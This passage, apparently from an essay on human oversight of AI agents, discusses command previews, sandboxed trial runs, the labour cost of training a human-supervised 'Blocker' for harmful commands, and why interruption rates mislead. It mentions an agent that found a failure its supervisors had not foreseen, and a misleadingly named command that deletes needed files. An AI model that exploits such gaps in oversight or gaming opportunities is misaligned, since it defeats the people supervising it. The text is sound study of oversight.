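People may also overestimate how much they are steering. In the image study, Vafa and colleagues had a program rewrite each user's first description without knowing the target. This achieved more than half of the improvement that people did. Some of the apparent control comes from having several attempts. If five attempts are equally likely to turn out well, the best will beat the first 80 per cent of the time, even without steering.

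None of this measures trust directly. Teaching a robot to pack gift bags did not make people trust it significantly more, so control doesn't always create confidence. But they used the robot only briefly, and the danger is greater with a system that has worked well for months.

### Language-model agents

An AI agent that works on a computer is in some ways easier to supervise than a robot. It can show its next command as text, and a person can usually read the command before it runs. The agent can also run code in an isolated copy of the system first, which Terry and colleagues recommend for checking the result. After this preview, the agent can return to the exact starting point, which a robot in a kitchen can't do.

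Command names can be misleading here too. A command called "clean up old files" may delete something the user needs, just as "move right" may send an arm to the wrong object. A smaller study by Vafa and colleagues found that people also had difficulty steering a language model towards a text the model itself had written.

Labour is the greater obstacle. Suppose a person needs ten seconds to read a proposed command, one command in 10,000 is harmful, and a Blocker needs 120 harmful examples. The formula from Pong gives 10 × 10,000 × 120 = 12 million seconds, or about 83 working weeks of 40 hours. Testers could shorten this by provoking harmful commands on purpose, as Saunders and colleagues suggest for games. But the Blocker would then learn from the failures that testers thought of and could miss others, such as the one that the agent in Road Runner found and its supervisors had not foreseen.

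How often users interrupt an agent is an ambiguous measure of supervision. A user may interrupt rarely because the agent works well, because she trusts it too much, or because she has stopped reading. Robot operators tend to step in when progress stalls. If users of software agents do the same, they will fail to interrupt an agent that is making rapid progress on the wrong task.
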